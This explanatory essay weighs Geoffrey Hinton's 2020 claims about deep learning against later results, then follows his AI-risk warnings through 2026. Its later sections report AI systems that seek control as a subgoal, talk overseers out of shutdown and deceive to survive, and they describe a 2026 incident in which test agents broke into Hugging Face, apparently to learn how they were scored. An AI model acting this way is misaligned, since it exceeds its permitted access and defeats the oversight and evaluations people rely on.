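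Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. The share of errors due to vision is more informative. It suggests that models have become better at reasoning than at perception, and that Hinton was right to treat vision as unsolved in his research on capsules and GLOM, though it doesn't show that his solution was right.

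### Robots that say what they are doing

In 2020 Hinton probably had in mind Lynch and Sermanet's robot at Google, which obeyed typed instructions but did not describe what it was doing. By 2025 some robots were much closer to his description. That April, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a network that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. It first produces a short phrase for the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then uses the phrase to produce the movements. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, writes out its reasoning in ordinary language as it works, for example when it sorts laundry by colour.

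π0.5 supports Hinton's argument about understanding better than the 2020 work did, because the phrase helps determine what the robot does and isn't just a recorded sentence an engineer attached to a movement. Marcus's test was cooking in a kitchen, however, and tidying one is still far short of that.

Hybrids have had some success with robots too. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, uses a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they are arranged, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a pure network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while her system needs a tenth of that and reaches 92% with 7,000. Hinton had acknowledged to Hao that people learn better than networks from little data, and adding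 symbols narrowed that gap on this task.

### How much was scale, and how much was new ideas?

Hinton said deep learning would need both conceptual breakthroughs and a large increase in scale. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of better methods and more computing power from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and that growth in computing power contributed even more to progress. However, they measured only how well models predict text, and their data end before reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

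Reasoning models are the best candidate for the kind of breakthrough Hinton asked for. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training an existing network on maths and coding problems with known answers. The network wrote out its working, a simple program checked the final answer, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. On a hard American school mathematics contest, the network's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The number of parameters did not change, so size can't explain the gain.

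Hinton's comparison with the brain has held up less well. DeepSeek's network has 671 billion parameters, about four times as many as GPT-3 and less than a hundredth of his figure for the brain. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 49 times as many as GPT-3. That is roughly 22 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. At least in this case, most of the growth has been in data, making the network less like humans, who have many connections and little experience. Later in 2025, DeepSeek reported that a model built on a network of about the same size could solve five of that year's six Olympiad problems, so matching the brain's number of connections was evidently not necessary for that.

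In *How to Rethink A.I.* (The New York Times, 2025), Marcus argued that scale had "worked for a while" but no longer did, pointing out that xAI's Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and was only moderately better. More recent evidence goes against him. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so new methods probably account for a good part of the acceleration.

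### Is a network with a calculator still deep learning?

In July 2025 Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the industry had adopted his idea without admitting it. Since 2023 OpenAI's models have been able to write Python programs, run them and use the results. Python is a symbolic system, so Marcus considers these models hybrids when they use it. He says the same of AlphaGo, the Go program that searched through possible moves with the help of neural networks, and of reasoning models that try several solutions and combine the results.

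One of Marcus's examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of rings between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger ring on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple found that models which had to list the moves themselves failed at eight rings, where the solution takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Models that could write a program for the puzzle did much better. Marcus's main example was Grok 4, whose score on a difficult exam rose dramatically when it could use tools. But those tools included web search, which is not the kind of symbolic reasoning he had been calling for.

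Hinton's side has a good answer to this, based on his remark to Hao that symbols belong to the outside world and that people think with vectors. A model that works out 17 × 24 by writing down 340, then 68, then 408 is using symbols as a person would on paper, but the steps between them, and the decision to use Python, are still operations on vectors. On this view, using external tools doesn't make the model a hybrid, and few people would say that an accountant has a hybrid brain because she uses a calculator.

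The 2025 Olympiad results are stronger evidence because they bear on whether the symbolic part is necessary. OpenAI's model had no Python and no proof checker. DeepSeek's Olympiad model had a checker, but it was another neural network, trained to grade proofs written in ordinary language. According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), only about 45% of the papers OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with computer-checkable proof code. OpenAI's models found the proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and the Lean version followed the next day.

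Marcus is also right about hybrids, systems that combine neural networks with symbolic tools. Hinton had mocked them for years, but they turned out to be very useful. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, the sort of mistake a proof checker catches. DeepSeek's training also relied on a small symbolic program to mark the answers. Engineers who took Hinton's advice to mean that they should keep programs away from networks would have built worse systems.

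However, Hinton's claim to Hao was about what deep learning will be able to do, and it doesn't require networks to work without tools. The evidence from mathematics favours that claim, unless "hybrid" covers every network that processes symbols, in which case GPT-3 was also a hybrid because it read and wrote words. Many of his colleagues still disagreed with him in early 2025. According to Scientific American, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members then, before that summer's Olympiad results, whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, and the vast majority said no.

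### Money or merit

Hao returned to the interview in *Empire of AI* (2025), in a passage that Marcus reprints in his essay on Grok 4. She quotes Hinton's comparison of GPT-3 with the brain and then his line that deep learning will be able to do everything. Like Marcus, she leaves out Hinton's remark that this would take conceptual breakthroughs, although her summary of his view mentions "even better neural networks".

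She sets Hinton's view against Marcus's but says that whether Marcus is right is "beside the point". She is concerned that neural networks won partly because they suited the companies paying for the research. The networks improve with data and computing power, which large technology firms have in abundance. She argues that funding therefore went almost entirely to one approach, leaving researchers little room to explore hybrids or other alternatives.

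*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) traces the problem back further, to the late 1980s. After a collapse in funding, the US government steered AI towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Researchers began to compete on benchmarks, standard datasets on which the most accurate predictions win. This made progress easy to see but gave researchers little reason to work on ideas that would not soon raise their scores. The ImageNet contest, through which Hinton's team became well known, used a benchmark of this kind.

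One reply is that symbolic AI lost because it didn't work well enough. Marcus concedes that purely symbolic systems were poor at recognising images and speech. Cyc, the most ambitious attempt to give a machine common sense by hand, began in 1984 and now holds more than 25 million statements and rules. One of its rules was that people love their children, which is true of most people but not all, and everyday knowledge is full of such exceptions. Leslie Kaelbling, an MIT roboticist who is happy to use symbolic methods where they help, told Nature that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, has argued since 2019 that methods that exploit more computing power keep outperforming hand-built knowledge.

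The timing is also evidence against money as the main cause. VentureBeat reports that worldwide investment in AI startups was $670 million in 2011 and $36 billion in 2020, so most of the money came after Hinton's team won ImageNet. Hao's account is more convincing for the years after 2012, when a company with billions to spend on AI had little reason to fund other approaches.

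## How Hinton came to warn about AI, 2023–2026

Hinton thought AI could be dangerous long before Hao interviewed him. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, also titled "The Doomsday Invention", is a 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about machines that outthink people and escape their control. It recounts a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton at a Royal Society conference in London. Hinton said that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he still did the research, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

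The magazine's reporter, Raffi Khatchadourian, asked him whether people could control such a machine. Hinton replied that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He gave one exception, a baby controlling its mother, which he attributed to "biological hardwiring".

By 2015, Hinton already had both of the worries he later voiced, that people might misuse AI and that machines might escape human control. He saw no urgency, because he didn't expect machines that capable before 2070. The lack of any discussion of danger in Hao's published interview therefore doesn't mean he had never thought about it.

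### The same numbers, read the other way

In early 2023, Hinton changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. That May he left Google so that he could speak freely, and told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought machines were very close to doing so (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The same week he spoke at EmTech Digital, run by the magazine that had hosted him and Hao in 2020. "I'm sounding the alarm," he told the audience, according to MIT Sloan. He later told The Spectator's Ben Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed that brains were better.

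Part of his argument reused a comparison he had given Hao to show how much room GPT-3 had to grow. In the 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, he compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the half a trillion to a trillion in the largest language models, and said that GPT-4 nevertheless knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. He repeated the argument that autumn to Scott Pelley of the television programme *60 Minutes*. Digital Scholarship quotes him as saying that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

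The gap is enormous at face value, since a network with a hundredth of the connections and a hundred times the knowledge stores 10,000 times as much per connection. But that figure measures how compactly a network stores knowledge, and a good learner is usually someone who learns a lot from each example. The models look much worse by that standard, because they read so much more than people do.

OpenAI has not published how much text GPT-4 trained on, but DeepSeek's network of 2025, which is of similar size to the ones Hinton had in mind, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 70 years:

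$$250\times 60\times 8\times 365\times 70\approx 3.1\text{ billion words}$$

The network was trained on about 3,600 times as much text as this unrealistically heavy reader would read. If it holds hundreds of times as much knowledge as a person, it has learned less from each word. The estimate is crude, since "hundreds of times" was a guess and people also learn from many things other than text.

Hinton answered this in the 2023 interview. Once a language model has finished its main training, it can pick up a new task from a few examples, and he thought the human advantage disappears when people are compared with a model at that stage. It's a fair point, because an adult learning a new card game also relies on decades of earlier experience. But when Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way, they kept its parameters fixed. The model was using what it had already learned, so the test can't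 show that its training algorithm was efficient.

Counting facts per connection also understates what the brain's connections do, because the brain uses them for walking, seeing and breathing as well as for remembering facts such as capital cities.

The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Hinton's, that networks can store a great deal in relatively few connections if someone trains them on enough text. His other argument, about how they process that much text, is better.

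### How copies of a network share what they learn

Hinton set out this argument in "Two Paths to Intelligence", a lecture he gave on 25 May 2023 for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. His abstract, in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), starts with hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but any two of them can run exactly the same program. A machine that learns could give up that ability and use cheap, low-power analog circuits, in which currents and voltages vary continuously and no two chips behave quite alike. It would learn to exploit the quirks of its own chip.

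The brain runs on about 30 watts, and its connection strengths suit only its own neurons. When the brain dies, the knowledge stored in them is lost, so Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal". A teacher can't copy her connection strengths into a student, so the student has to listen to what she says and adjust his own connections until he would say something similar.

Digital networks have a faster method, weight sharing:

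1. Engineers make many identical copies of a network, with the same value for every weight.
2. Each copy reads different material and works out how it would change each weight to reduce its own errors.
3. The copies pool these changes, and the system takes the average for each weight.
4. Every copy applies the average, so all of them are identical again and can go on to the next batch.

For a single weight $w$ and $n$ copies, where copy $i$ proposes the change $\Delta w_i$, this is

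$$w\leftarrow w+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta w_i$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in each of three copies of a model. The first copy trains on law reports and computes a change of +0.03, the second trains on medical papers and computes −0.01, and the third trains on novels and computes +0.01. The average change is +0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in every copy. Repeating this for every weight over millions of batches gives all the copies some benefit from the law reports, although only one trained on them. Analog machines can't share learning this way, because the same weight has a different effect on each chip.

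Daniliants' *Hinton*, a set of notes on one of Hinton's later lectures, reports his figures: copies of a model can exchange trillions of bits each time they synchronise, whereas a sentence carries about 100 bits. Even one trillion bits equals ten billion sentences, which would take a person about 950 years to say at one every three seconds, without sleeping.

These figures compare how much two channels can carry, not how much knowledge passes through them. Many of the changes that copies exchange are tiny or redundant, while a short sentence such as "the bridge is out" can be very useful to a listener who already knows the road. Copies also share what they learn only while their weights are changing, so Hinton's remark to Lazarus that when one agent learns something, "all the others know it instantly", isn't true of copies that answer questions with fixed weights.

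The advantage is real even if it is much smaller than claimed, and companies already use it to train large models. Hinton gave Lazarus the example of a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a disease that most doctors never see.

This weakens the argument about connections. If thousands of copies can read in parallel and pool the results, a network may know so much simply because it has read so much. Its learning algorithm could be no better than the brain's, or even worse. Which explanation is right makes little difference to his warning, because a machine that learns inefficiently from a million lifetimes of experience could still know more than anyone alive.

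The two arguments together shortened his forecast. In a 2023 Guardian interview, reprinted by Technology Times, he expected the critical period in five to 20 years, but he would not rule out one year or a hundred and said he had "huge uncertainty". The University of Toronto also cites the rapid improvement of models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM as a cause.

### Control as a means to other goals

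A machine can be very knowledgeable without being dangerous, so Hinton's warning also depended on a claim about goals. In November 2023, he said in The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* that there is "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control".

An AI system that carries out long tasks has to set itself subgoals. To book a trip, it must find the dates, then get access to a calendar and a payment card. Some subgoals are useful for nearly any task, such as getting more access, money and computing power, and not being switched off. A capable enough system could work this out even if no one had designed it to seek power. Hinton argued on *60 Minutes* that if such a system were also much better than people at persuasion, an off switch would be little protection, because the system could talk the person in charge out of using it. Fortune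 (2023) reports that he could see no path that guaranteed safety.

Bostrom had made much the same argument in his book. The argument is weakest where it moves from "control would help" to "the system will seek control". Getting control takes effort and may provoke a reaction, and most people pursue ordinary goals without trying to get it. A system that had learned to stop at the limits people set, or whose tasks were short, might never have enough reason to try. Hinton replies that nobody knows how to make sure a system turns out that way.

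The events of July 2026 provided some evidence for Hinton's argument. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test. Nobody had asked them to take control of another company's computers, but doing so was useful for another goal, which is the pattern Hinton described. Because that goal was limited, we can't tell from the break-in whether such agents would go on gathering control once they had what they needed.

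### Mothers and babies

In August 2025 Hinton proposed that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that the systems would still care about people after becoming more intelligent than them. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying. The relationship between mother and baby was the exception he had mentioned to Khatchadourian ten years earlier.

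The proposal is based on the premise that people will not stay in charge by being stronger or cleverer than AI. A baby is neither stronger nor cleverer than its mother, but it gets its way because she can't bear to ignore it. In a lecture transcribed by CEO Interviews, Hinton said he had become slightly more optimistic about designing AI that cares about humans, though he compared looking more than a few years ahead to "looking into fog".

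Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal care does not yet have a method. Evolution produced maternal care over many generations, and Hinton has not explained what training would produce it in a network. Testing for it would also be difficult, because a system that can deceive people can also pretend to care about them. In December 2025, Ma (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* that Hinton was "probably more worried" than in 2023, partly because he thought AI systems would deceive people to stay in existence and finish their tasks. Even complete success would leave people with less say over their own lives than most of them would like, since a good mother often overrules her baby.

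### Hinton's warnings in autumn 2026

Hinton's timeline was much shorter by 6 October 2026, when he gave a podcast interview. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that he thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety tests. He did not expect AI development to stop, and did not think people should refuse to use AI. He had recently given GPT a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm, and it designed and ran the experiments in minutes, work that would once have taken him a week.

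A week later, he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

Booth (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*, interviewed Hinton for The Guardian on 3 November. Hinton said of AI that humanity might have been "better off never developing it". He compared the Hugging Face break-in to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did limited damage but served as a warning. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his prediction of something worse: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." His examples were an AI-powered attack that causes a huge loss of electrical power and a failure that shuts down the financial system for a week. He thought the world would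 recover and that its leaders might then pay attention.

Most of his warnings have no deadline, but this one will have been wrong if nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2027.

According to Sina's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, Hinton also wants governments to create an independent agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give the agency statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. He cited thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects, as an example of what happens when companies can sell a product first and face lawsuits later. The comparison has limits, because a drug does roughly the same thing in every patient, while a model's effects depend heavily on the tools and access people give it. He denied being a "doomer" and said his instinct was that people still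 had control and could probably do something if they made an enormous effort.

On 20 November, Kennedy (2026) published her conversation with Geoffrey Hinton for Channel 4 News, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Asked whether AI might exterminate humanity, he said there was "a significant chance of that". Kennedy writes that he believes AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help, and that he wants to slow everything down. He was pleased that Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns about the dangers, but he doubted its argument that it should continue in case China gets there first.

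### Huang and the bus

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a New York Times podcast in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered in The Guardian, as Constantin reports, that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. He argued that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He also said that people had recently dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

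Huang is wrong about "all", though Hinton's forecast about radiologists was badly wrong. Huang's objection to the 10% to 20% figure is stronger. Bus companies have records of crashes, but no such record exists for machines more intelligent than people, so the figure is a personal judgement. The bus reply explains what to do if that judgement is roughly right, but gives no reason to believe it. Hinton doesn't need much precision, though, because most people would want the brakes inspected even if the chance of a crash were 1%.

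### Software and minds

In *Empire of AI*, Hao traces existential fears to a habit of likening software to human minds. Some of Hinton's reasoning is open to this criticism. His brain comparison works only if a parameter resembles a synapse, and he wants machines to have maternal instincts, a very human trait. According to Daniliants' notes, he also argued that some chatbots may already have subjective experience.

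But Hinton's fear in 2023 came from a difference between AI systems and brains. Unlike brains, digital copies of a model can share weights. He now calls AI systems "alien beings". The argument about control doesn't require a humanlike mind either, only a system that is good at finding ways to achieve a goal. Hao's criticism weakens his estimate of how intelligent the machines are more than his account of what an intelligent machine might do.

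Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has more technical doubts. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine would have it only if someone built it in. Hinton's subgoal argument is a direct reply to this, since control can be useful even to a system with no drive to dominate. LeCun also told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that language models were less intelligent than a cat, because they lacked lasting memory, a model of the physical world and the ability to reason and plan. The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 have badly weakened his claim about reasoning, though the physical world is still harder for AI.

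Hinton and LeCun agree more about remedies than about risk. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of his own plan. He wants to build AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within built-in limits that include empathy and submission to humans. LeCun expects engineers to manage this, but Hinton thinks they may run out of time.

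### Harms already here

Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is hurting now. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. Hao reported on the paper for MIT Technology Review, which had published her interview with Hinton a month earlier. Hinton was still at Google then. When CNN asked him in May 2023 about colleagues who had raised concerns earlier, he said that their concerns were not "as existentially serious" as his.

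The answer was dismissive, and in it he ranked harms by how bad they could be while ignoring how certain they are. His wider record is better. He told Bostrom in 2015 that he feared political misuse. He warned of mass unemployment in the November 2026 Guardian interview, and of "a huge gap between rich and poor" in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. The approval agency he wants would have to weigh ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones.

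Bostrom had the opposite fear in 2015, that concern about privacy, jobs and driverless cars would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public opinion, though, and a government with limited time to legislate may still have to choose which of the two to address.
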